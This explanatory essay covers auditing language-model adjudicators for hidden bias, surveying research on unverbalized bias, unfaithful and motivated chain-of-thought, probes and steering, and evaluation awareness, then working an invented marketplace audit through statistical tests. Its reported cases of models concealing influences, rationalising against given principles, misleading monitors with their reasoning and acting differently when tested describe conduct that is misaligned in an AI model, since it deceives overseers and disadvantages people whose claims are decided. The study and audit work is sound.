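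3. **Make matched variants.** Another model writes two versions of each file, one with the feature and one with its opposite or without it. A checking model discards features whose variants also change something else, which eliminated 42 percent of the candidates.
4. **Test for effects.** The tested model decides both versions. The program starts with about 200 files and adds more in stages, dropping features that are unlikely to show an effect.
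5. **Check the reasoning.** Another model reads the reasoning wherever the two decisions differ. If more than 30 percent of those responses cite the feature as a reason, the program drops it. Any feature that still has a significant effect counts as an unverbalized bias.

The statistical test in the fourth step ignores files on which both versions get the same decision. If b files favour one version and c favour the other, the size of the imbalance is

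z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

A z-score above 2 or below -2 would arise by chance about one time in twenty. Arcuschin and colleagues made the threshold stricter in proportion to the number of features they tested.

The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. Every model had at least one unverbalized bias. The gender biases always favoured women, and the racial or ethnic biases always favoured the minority group. The search also found biases that earlier studies had not looked for: one model favoured Spanish speakers for a job that did not require Spanish, and two were more willing to lend to people who wrote formally. The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

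One of the two largest effects was in Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions. In one example, a 55-year-old janitor with a reported income of $156,564 applied for a motorcycle loan. When the file listed him as Caucasian, the model found the income implausible for a janitor, suspected fraud and rejected him. When it listed him as African American, the model described the same income as strong and approved the loan. Neither explanation cited his ethnicity, and the pattern fits the definition of motivated reasoning.

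A single pair is weak evidence, though, because the model decided each version only once and its output was partly random. The published effect and significance level imply that the two decisions differed on roughly 150 of 1,490 files, with about 120 favouring the African American applicant and 30 the Caucasian one. If the 30 were random, about 30 of the 120 probably were too, and the janitor's case may be one of them. Running each of his two files a hundred times would show whether it was, a test nobody could run on a judge.

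To test the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to apply particular biases, either secretly or openly. The program found 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly did not flag any of the 40 open ones. The model that checked whether a response cited a given feature agreed with human readers on 84 percent of 100 responses. When they disagreed, the model had mostly counted a feature as cited and the readers had not, so the program is more likely to miss an unverbalized bias than to report one falsely.

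The rule about citations has a serious gap, because it counts a feature as cited even when the model dismisses it. Grok 4.1 Fast often noted an applicant's likely race and sometimes called it irrelevant. Under the rule, a model that did this and then decided by race anyway would not count as having unverbalized bias. An auditor should not drop any feature that changes the model's decisions, cited or not, and should have a lawyer decide which ones the governing law allows.

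### What an omission proves

A model that fails to mention an influence has not necessarily given false reasons. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a short text cannot list everything that affected an answer, so an omission may only make the account incomplete. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured one option, and examined responses in which the hint had changed the answer.

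With repeated sampling, the reasoning sometimes mentioned the hint. Over 16 attempts per question, Gemma 3 4B's reasoning mentioned the professor at least once on nearly 90 percent of questions, although for two other small models the figure was under half. When formatting conveyed the hint, more attempts hardly increased mentions of it. A single response that omits an influence is therefore weak evidence that the model never reports it. But a tenant gets only one ruling, so it doesn't help them if the model would have reported the influence in another run.

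The result also depends on which text the auditor reads. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a keyword search found the hint acknowledged in about 87.5 percent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. An office that keeps only the final answers would lose much of the evidence.

Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether reasoning that never mentions a hint can still carry its influence, using a method called causal mediation analysis. An auditor could apply the method to a matched pair. Suppose the model reads file L, about a likeable tenant, and writes reasoning R_L, then reads file U, about an unlikeable one, and writes R_U. Let p(file, reasoning) be the probability that it rules for the tenant when the auditor gives it that file with that reasoning already filled in. Then

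direct effect = p(L, R_U) − p(U, R_U)

indirect effect = p(U, R_L) − p(U, R_U).

If p(U, R_U) is 40 percent, p(L, R_U) is 45 percent and p(U, R_L) is 65 percent, the direct effect is 5 percentage points and the indirect effect is 25. The tenant's character has affected the ruling mostly by changing the arguments, as in motivated reasoning. If the direct effect were 25 points and the indirect effect 5, the ruling would depend on the tenant's character and hardly at all on the arguments, so the stated reasons would be closer to rationalization. Experiments on judges can't separate the two this way, because nobody can make a judge continue from someone else's thoughts.

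The auditor would have to delete any description of the tenant from the transplanted reasoning, or the likeable facts would be transplanted too. In Zaman and Srivastava's main experiment, reasoning that did not mention the professor's hint still carried a significant part of the hint's influence in every model and task. Those models were small, and the results for larger ones were mixed.

### Whether the cited law affected the verdict

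A model's stated reasons can also cite something that had no influence. In *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), Sadhu, Arora and Seth gave open models the facts of a case and asked about the relevant legal authority, then repeated the question with an unrelated authority. For instance, if prison staff read a detainee's medical letters, that may violate the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, but it does not obviously engage Article 3, which forbids torture.

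The models named the right authority in 67 to 100 percent of responses. Changing that authority altered the verdict in only 30 to 77 percent of cases from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court, depending on the model. Some unchanged verdicts could have been right under both authorities, so Sadhu and colleagues looked separately at 12 contract cases in which the two authorities required different answers. A perfect reader would have changed its answer in all 12, but the models changed theirs in 50 to 67 percent. Each case moves that figure by about 8 points.

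In another test, Sadhu and colleagues replaced a precedent's name with "Doe v. Roe", and the models changed their answers at most 22 percent of the time. The low rate is poor evidence that they ignored the law, because the surrounding text still described it. Changing the content of a rule would be more informative. If a statute allows 30 days for an appeal and the auditor changes it to 60, an appeal filed on day 45 should become timely. If the model cites the new deadline and still rejects the appeal, it is not applying the rule it cites.

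### Reading a model's internal activity

A language model represents the text it reads and writes as long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on these activations to predict something about the model's behaviour. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, used probes to detect when a hint had changed a model's answer.

Mirtaheri and Belkin gave three small open models (Qwen 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B) multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's suggestion, a label in the formatting or an answer that the model appeared to have given already. They called a response "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted answer, "aligned" if it would have chosen that answer anyway and "resistant" if it kept its own. For hints from an expert or in the formatting, they excluded responses whose reasoning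 mentioned the hint.

The measure of accuracy was AUC, which here is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random motivated response than to a random response of another kind. Guessing gives 50 percent. The probes scored between 65 and 82 percent before the model had written any reasoning.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also compared the probes with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that read the question, hint, reasoning and answer. A probe used before the reasoning distinguished motivated responses from aligned ones about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading it. A probe used after the reasoning did better, clearly for Qwen and Gemma but only slightly for Llama. A stronger model than GPT-5-nano might have matched the later probe.

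These probes may not detect motivated reasoning, because a model can register a hint and still reason fairly. Another set of probes identified the hinted answer with more than 86 percent accuracy for Qwen and Gemma, even when the model had not followed the hint.

Motivated and aligned responses both end in the hinted answer, so a probe needs more than the hint to separate them, but it could rely on whether that answer is correct. Suppose a model alone gets 80 of 100 four-option questions right, and researchers then hint at each option in turn. Of the 100 hints that match the model's own answer, 80 are correct, compared with only 20 of the 300 that don't match. If the model switches to the hinted answer in a third of those 300 cases, it produces 100 motivated responses, about 93 of them wrong. A probe that detected only whether an answer was wrong would then correctly classify 93 of the 100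 motivated responses and 80 of the 100 aligned ones, for an AUC of about 87 percent. Mirtaheri and Belkin acknowledge that models may process correct and misleading hints differently, and that they do not know which features their probes use.

Changing a model's activations gives better evidence of a cause than reading them does. Karvonen and Marks subtracted a model's average activations for one racial group from those for another to get a direction associated with race. They then moved every candidate's activations to the midpoint along that direction, and did the same for gender. In the open models, this typically reduced the hiring gaps to under 1 percentage point, so the models' internal representation of race or gender probably caused them.

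Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied a model's decision about whether to use a software tool. They could often predict the decision before the model began its reasoning. When they pushed the model's activations towards the opposite choice, the decision changed in 7 to 79 percent of examples, and the reasoning often justified the new choice.

Other models seem to decide later. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that early probes were much less accurate on most tasks for the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B than for models not built to reason, and that similar pushes to its activations hardly ever changed its answers. On one task the early probe was accurate but the pushes still didn't change the answers, so a probe can read an answer from a signal that doesn't control it. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that a model's decision about whether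 to intervene became readable only near the end of its reasoning. Auditors therefore cannot assume that a model has decided before it starts to write.

A multiple-choice hint that looks like the model's own earlier answer resembles the Shenzhen procedure, in which a judge picks the result and a model writes the reasons. A likeable tenant is a different kind of influence, because likeability does not specify an answer. The test questions also had known answers, while a hard case may have a reasonable argument for each side. The models followed hints more often on common-sense questions than on algebra, which suggests that hints could matter more where the law is unsettled.

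An auditor would need new training examples to use a probe on legal cases. The auditor could run the model repeatedly on many matched pairs and mark the files on which the irrelevant fact changes the usual ruling. The auditor could then train the probe on some disputes and test it on others. Probing requires access to the model's activations, which a court that rents a commercial model usually lacks.

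### Training against written principles

Training can give a model a preferred result, just as a hint in the prompt can. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) rewarded a small model, Llama 3 8B, for behaviour that would break principles they gave it later. In one experiment, they rewarded it for recommending immediate payoffs, then gave it written principles that favoured larger, delayed payoffs. In other experiments, they rewarded risky choices, safe choices, delayed payoffs or compliance with harmful requests, then gave it principles that required the opposite.

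As training went on, the model followed the principles less and increasingly reinterpreted them in its reasoning to permit what it had learned to do. In one response, it recommended the smaller immediate payoff and played down the principle against that choice by suggesting that the later payoff might not be needed. In the experiments on payoffs and risk, the prompt had the model give its first view before working through the principles, which invites it to justify that view. A stricter prompt improved compliance, but in most experiments the model still followed the principles less as training continued.

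An agency could create the same conflict by accident. If it rewarded a model for matching past benefit decisions, many of which were wrongly strict, and then instructed it to resolve doubts in the claimant's favour, the model might learn to write that there was no doubt. Howe and Carroll's training data conflicted with the principles throughout, so their results do not show what effect a small share of bad examples would have.

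Howe and Carroll had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, grade the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of them also graded 50 responses from one experiment on the same scale. The two sets of scores matched in 27 cases and were within one point in 46, though in one case one grader gave a 1 and the other a 5. When Howe and Carroll counted scores of 3 or more as motivated, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), was 0.80.

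The agreement is good for a small sample, but it shows only that a person and a model identified similar things in the text. Here the researchers knew what had influenced the model because they had trained it, whereas a grader reading an ordinary legal file would have to recognise a biased argument without knowing the cause. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) examined reasoning in which models deferred to a user's view. On questions with a right answer, the most common sign was a sudden switch to the user's answer at the end. On questions without one, the models built one-sided arguments, which are harder to tell from honest advocacy.

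Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, which misreports how the model reached its answer. A model could record its reasoning accurately and still have slanted every step towards one result. Such reasoning can mislead a reviewer. A small model used as a monitor sometimes detected a breach from the answer alone but approved it after reading the reasoning, while a larger one rarely made this mistake. An office that uses a second model to review rulings should therefore have it judge each result against the file and the rule twice, before and after it sees the reasoning. If the two judgements differ, the ruling should go to a person.

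## An audit worked through on one machine adjudicator

This example uses an invented online marketplace for home repairs, with invented audit results. The marketplace decides contract claims between customers and the tradespeople who advertise on it. Both sides upload documents, and there is no hearing. A language model applies a written code and drafts a decision, which a staff member signs. The decision binds the tradesperson. Under Article 4 of the code, a customer who reports a defect within 14 days can recover the cost of fixing it. Under Article 5, anyone who relies on an agreement must produce an "adequate written record" of it. The model has some discretion over what counts as "adequate", and an auditor wants to know whether it uses that discretion evenly.

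### Fixing the irrelevant facts

Before any tests, three contract lawyers read the code and list the facts that should not affect who wins. They agree on five: the customer's occupation, family situation, apparent nationality and politeness, and whether the tradesperson gives to charity. If they made the list after seeing the results, they could probably find a legal excuse for any gap.

For occupation, the auditor plans to compare a hospice nurse with a debt collector. One lawyer objects that Article 9 protects customers who could not have understood a technical term, and a debt collector may know more about contracts than a nurse. The auditor therefore leaves out claims that depend on Article 9, a decision that could not have been made from statistics. Pruss and Allen (2025) argue similarly in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that judges who consult language models on what words mean still have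 to make a value judgement, because applying a legal term always involves one.

The auditor draws 400 claims at random from the past year, changes the names, dates and sums, and adds one sentence about the customer's job. The two versions of each claim must differ only in that sentence. If the nurse's version also says she was on a night shift when the plumber called, the model could properly treat that as an excuse for replying late. A second person compares each pair line by line.

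### Running the same file twice

The auditor first submits each of the 400 files twice, unchanged, in a fresh session each time. The winner changes in 24 files, or 6 percent. The winner should therefore change in about 24 of the matched pairs even if the model ignores occupation, roughly 12 in each direction. Control pairs that differ only in the customer's street give a similar result, with 11 changes one way and 13 the other.

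Real models vary widely on this measure. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked three models about 500 US federal appeals on which the judges had split, putting each case to each model 20 times at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 gave both answers on 10.6 percent of the cases, GPT-4o on 43 percent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 percent. Those models are old, the cases were hard, and 20 attempts give a stray answer more chances to appear than two do.

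Some newer models are steadier, at least when grading text. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same verdict all eight times in 91.1 percent of 774 cases. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three models mark Thai bar-exam essays repeatedly at temperature zero. Claude 4.6 Opus was almost perfectly consistent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro varied more.

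An overall score can stay nearly the same even when many of the individual decisions behind it change. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a model compared other models' answers. On an identical rerun, 21.2 percent of individual outcomes changed, but the overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points.

### Testing the changed results

The auditor now runs the 400 pairs, randomising the order of the parties' statements as Suttle and Lillis did in their trials. In 358 pairs the same party wins both versions. In 30 the customer wins as a nurse and loses as a debt collector, and in 12 it is the other way round.

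McNemar's test uses only the 42 pairs that changed, since the others show no preference. If occupation made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With b changes in one direction and c in the other, the statistic is

M = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 324/42 ≈ 7.7.

The statistic is the square of the z-score used in the automated search for unverbalized biases. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5 percent of the time, and a value of 7.7 or more about 0.5 percent of the time. An exact coin-toss calculation gives 0.8 percent instead of 0.5.

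The statistic does not give the size of the effect. For that, the auditor divides the imbalance by all 400 pairs, which gives 18/400, or 4.5 percentage points. The margin of error is

1.96 × √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n = 1.96 × √(42 − 324/400) / 400 ≈ 3.1 points,

so the true gap is probably between 1.4 and 7.6 points. The 12 changes in the debt collector's favour are about what random variation would produce, so it probably accounts for about 12 of the 30 in the nurse's favour as well. Only repeated runs of each file would show which ones.

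The audit tested five factors, including occupation, and each additional test raises the chance of a false alarm. If none of the five mattered and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm at the 5 percent level would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 percent. With twenty factors it would be 64 percent. A simple correction divides the 5 percent by the number of tests. For five factors the threshold becomes 1 percent, which requires M to exceed 6.6, and the occupation result is still significant. For twenty factors the threshold would be 0.25 percent, M would have to exceed 9.1, and the occupation result would not be significant. An auditor who tried twenty factors and reported only occupation would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

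The correction also makes small biases harder to find. With 400 pairs, five factors and this much random variation, an observed gap has to reach about 4 points to count as statistically significant. The auditor would need about 4,600 pairs to have even a 50% chance of detecting a true gap of 1 point.

### Reading the reasons and reversing the rule

The 30 pairs that favoured the nurse contain 60 written decisions, and only two cite the customer's job as a reason. In most of the others, the adjudicator relies on Article 5, finding the written record adequate in one version of the case and inadequate in the other.

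To look for a double standard, the auditor takes 100 pairs in which the same party won both versions and removes all references to occupation. Using only the 30 pairs in which the winner changed would be misleading. A decision against a customer naturally demands more of the customer, so lawyers would find the debt collector's decisions stricter even if every change were random. Two lawyers decide together which decision in each of the 100 pairs demanded more proof from the customer. They pick the debt collector's decision in 31 pairs and the nurse's in 14, and see no difference in 55. M is (31 − 14)²/45, or about 6.4, and a value at least that large would arise by chance about 1 percent of the time. The customer's job seems to affect how the model treats evidence even when it does not change the winner.

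There could be an innocent explanation. Debt collection involves a lot of paperwork, so the model may have learned to require better records in any dispute that mentions it. If so, the model should also be stricter with the tradesperson when the customer is a debt collector. The auditor tests this with 200 pairs in which the customer's record is thin and 200 mirrored pairs in which the tradesperson's is. The table shows how often the model counted the thin record against the party relying on it.

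| Party with the thin record | Customer is a nurse | Customer is a debt collector | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | 96 of 200 (48%) | 114 of 200 (57%) | +9 points |
| Tradesperson | 150 of 200 (75%) | 132 of 200 (66%) | −9 points |

The model is stricter when strictness hurts the debt collector and more lenient when strictness would help it. The two changes differ by 18 points, with a margin of error of about 8 points if about 37 pairs changed in each set. A general expectation of good paperwork cannot explain this, because it would have moved both rows in the same direction. The pattern fits the definition of motivated reasoning in a machine adjudicator.

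### Deciding when to act

The marketplace and the auditor agreed in advance how to act on the results. The model must stop drafting decisions if a gap is significant on the corrected test and the best estimate of it exceeds 2 points. The model passes on a factor only if the whole range of plausible gaps lies within 2 points of zero. Any other result requires running more pairs. The gap for occupation meets both conditions for stopping, so the model must stop drafting decisions.

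The 2-point limit cannot be derived from statistics because it is a judgement about how much unfairness the marketplace can accept. Among 1,000 claims with job descriptions as stark as these, a 4.5-point gap means about 45 different results. Claims that never mention a job may be unaffected.

Under these rules, 400 pairs are enough to fail the model but not to clear it. Even if the changes split evenly, 12 each way, the margin of error would be 1.96 × √24/400, or 2.4 points, which exceeds the limit. Clearing the model would take about 580 pairs, so the marketplace should not treat "no significant difference" as a pass.

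Stopping the model helps only if the staff who would take over decide claims better, and they may have sympathies of their own, as the judges in the forged-visa experiment did. The marketplace should test its staff on the same kind of pairs, showing each person only one version of a claim.

The auditor also has to work out which results were wrong. The three lawyers decide the 42 changed claims without seeing the customer's job, and agree on 26 of them, so one of the model's two decisions on each of those claims was wrong. On the other 16 the lawyers split, so neither result is clearly wrong, but it is still unfair if a customer's job decided between them. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had a legal expert review pairs of opposite answers from the same model, and the expert found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently.

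Consistent answers can still be wrong. In tests on contract documents, *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) found that models sometimes repeated the same wrong answer, which counts as perfect agreement. A matched-pair audit would miss a model that misread Article 4 in the same way for nurses and debt collectors.

### Recognised tests and changed models

A model that recognises an audit may behave better than usual. It may also behave worse, as *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out, if it concludes that nothing in a simulation has consequences. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how models' own values slanted their answers, and found that adding a sentence saying the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the measured bias in almost all the models tested.

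The auditor can use the same sentence as a check. If the occupation gap shrinks from 4.5 points to 1 when the prompt announces a test, the model was probably not treating the original files as a test. If the gap is small both times, the model may be fair or may have recognised the test from the start. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise did, which suggests less cause for concern. But it also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. The best precaution is to send the test files in the same format and through the same system as live claims.

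Published experiments are poor test material, and the marketplace's unpublished files are safer. A model may have read about the father and the hired killer and learned that it should treat them alike. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme changed the names in their cases for this reason, but a distinctive story can remain recognisable under new names.

An audit result also applies only to the version, instructions and settings that the auditor tested. A new version can decide differently, as it did in the Lemon disputes. An office that requests whichever version is newest may not know that its model has been replaced. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used a "latest" label for one of its models, and its main runs did not record which version answered. The marketplace should request a fixed version, record it with every decision, and repeat the audit whenever it changes the model or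 the instructions.

### Results without real reasons

Some philosophers would object to the model even if it passed every test. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, imagines a monster that predicts a human judge's written decisions word for word from statistical patterns in earlier texts. In one case, it orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. The real basis of the order is that certain words tend to appear with certain others, which gives Tom no reason to pay. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks the same problem applies to all AI of the present kind, however accurate it becomes, because it works from correlations. The legal arguments in an AI's opinion might justify the result, but the AI did not base its decision on them.

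The law professor Eugene Volokh, whose view Ebrahimi Afrouzi discusses, thinks an AI judge needs to give persuasive arguments for its decision but not to explain how it reached that decision. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that the law can often justify more than one result. In those cases, a result is right partly because an acceptable process produced it, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi does not accept a process based on correlations. This reply applies best to claims like the 16 on which the lawyers split, where the written arguments cannot show why one side should have won.

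But nobody requires human judges to prove that their reasons produced their decisions. An appeal court asks whether the reasons support the result, so an opinion written to fit a hunch, like Hutcheson's, can pass. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that if human judges had no real reasons either, this would discredit courts without justifying machines. The standard is also low, since a judge who applies a rule mechanically meets it. The existence of a rule is at least the right kind of reason. Ebrahimi Afrouzi admits that juries are a harder case because they give no reasons.

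If mechanical rule-following is enough, it matters whether the model's decisions depend on the rules. The auditor can check this by changing the deadline in Article 4 and seeing whether the results change. The imaginary monster would also pass, because it would predict that a judge would apply the new deadline. No test of behaviour can therefore settle the objection. The objection also assumes that AI only predicts what people would decide, which is doubtful for current models because developers also train them on problems with checkable answers, where predicting a common human mistake earns no reward.

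A more practical objection applies whatever counts as real reasoning. *Judicial Requirements for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) says that the parties, appeal courts and the public must be able to check every step of a decision. A debt collector who loses under Article 5 can argue that her record was adequate. She cannot challenge the influence of her job, because the decision does not mention it and only a comparison of hundreds of files revealed it. She needs both good reasons in her own case and a good audit result, because the reasons do not protect her from this bias and the audit does not tell her why she lost. The paper concludes that AI is currently most useful for simple, repetitive cases, and as a "sparring partner" for human experts in complex ones.

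### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it is meant to help a court interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. The same applies to dispute resolution outside court if the outcome has legal effects. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include systems that draft judgments or small-claims decisions. They exclude simple search tools and exempt programs that only polish the style of a judge's text. An outcome that binds only the trader still has legal effects, so the Act would probably cover the invented marketplace if it operated in the EU and counted as a dispute resolution body.

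The requirements for high-risk systems on risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets 2 December 2027 as the starting date for AI used in adjudication. The original date was 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Systems already in use on the new date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The regulation also lets organisations that supply or use AI process sensitive data such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to detect bias.

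The Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The guide *EU AI Act Article 86* says this right applies from 2 August 2026, but the rules that define high-risk systems now start in December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then. The right does not require proof that the stated reasons caused the result. Separately, 2025 amendments to EU law on consumer disputes entitle the parties to know when a dispute body uses automated decision-making and to request human review of the outcome. Member states must put those amendments into national law.

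Rules elsewhere are less settled. The Supreme Court of India issued draft AI regulations in June 2026 (*Beyond the Courtroom*, Kluwer Arbitration Blog). In South Africa, an older case about a human assistant may offer guidance. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, Milo (2026) recalls drafting an arbitration award as a trainee. The losing party challenged the award, but the Supreme Court of Appeal upheld it because the parties had agreed to such help, which could include a first draft written under the arbitrator's direction. In the United States, suing a judge for relying on AI may not be an option. A federal court upheld the immunity of a judge accused of outsourcing an entire ruling to AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*.
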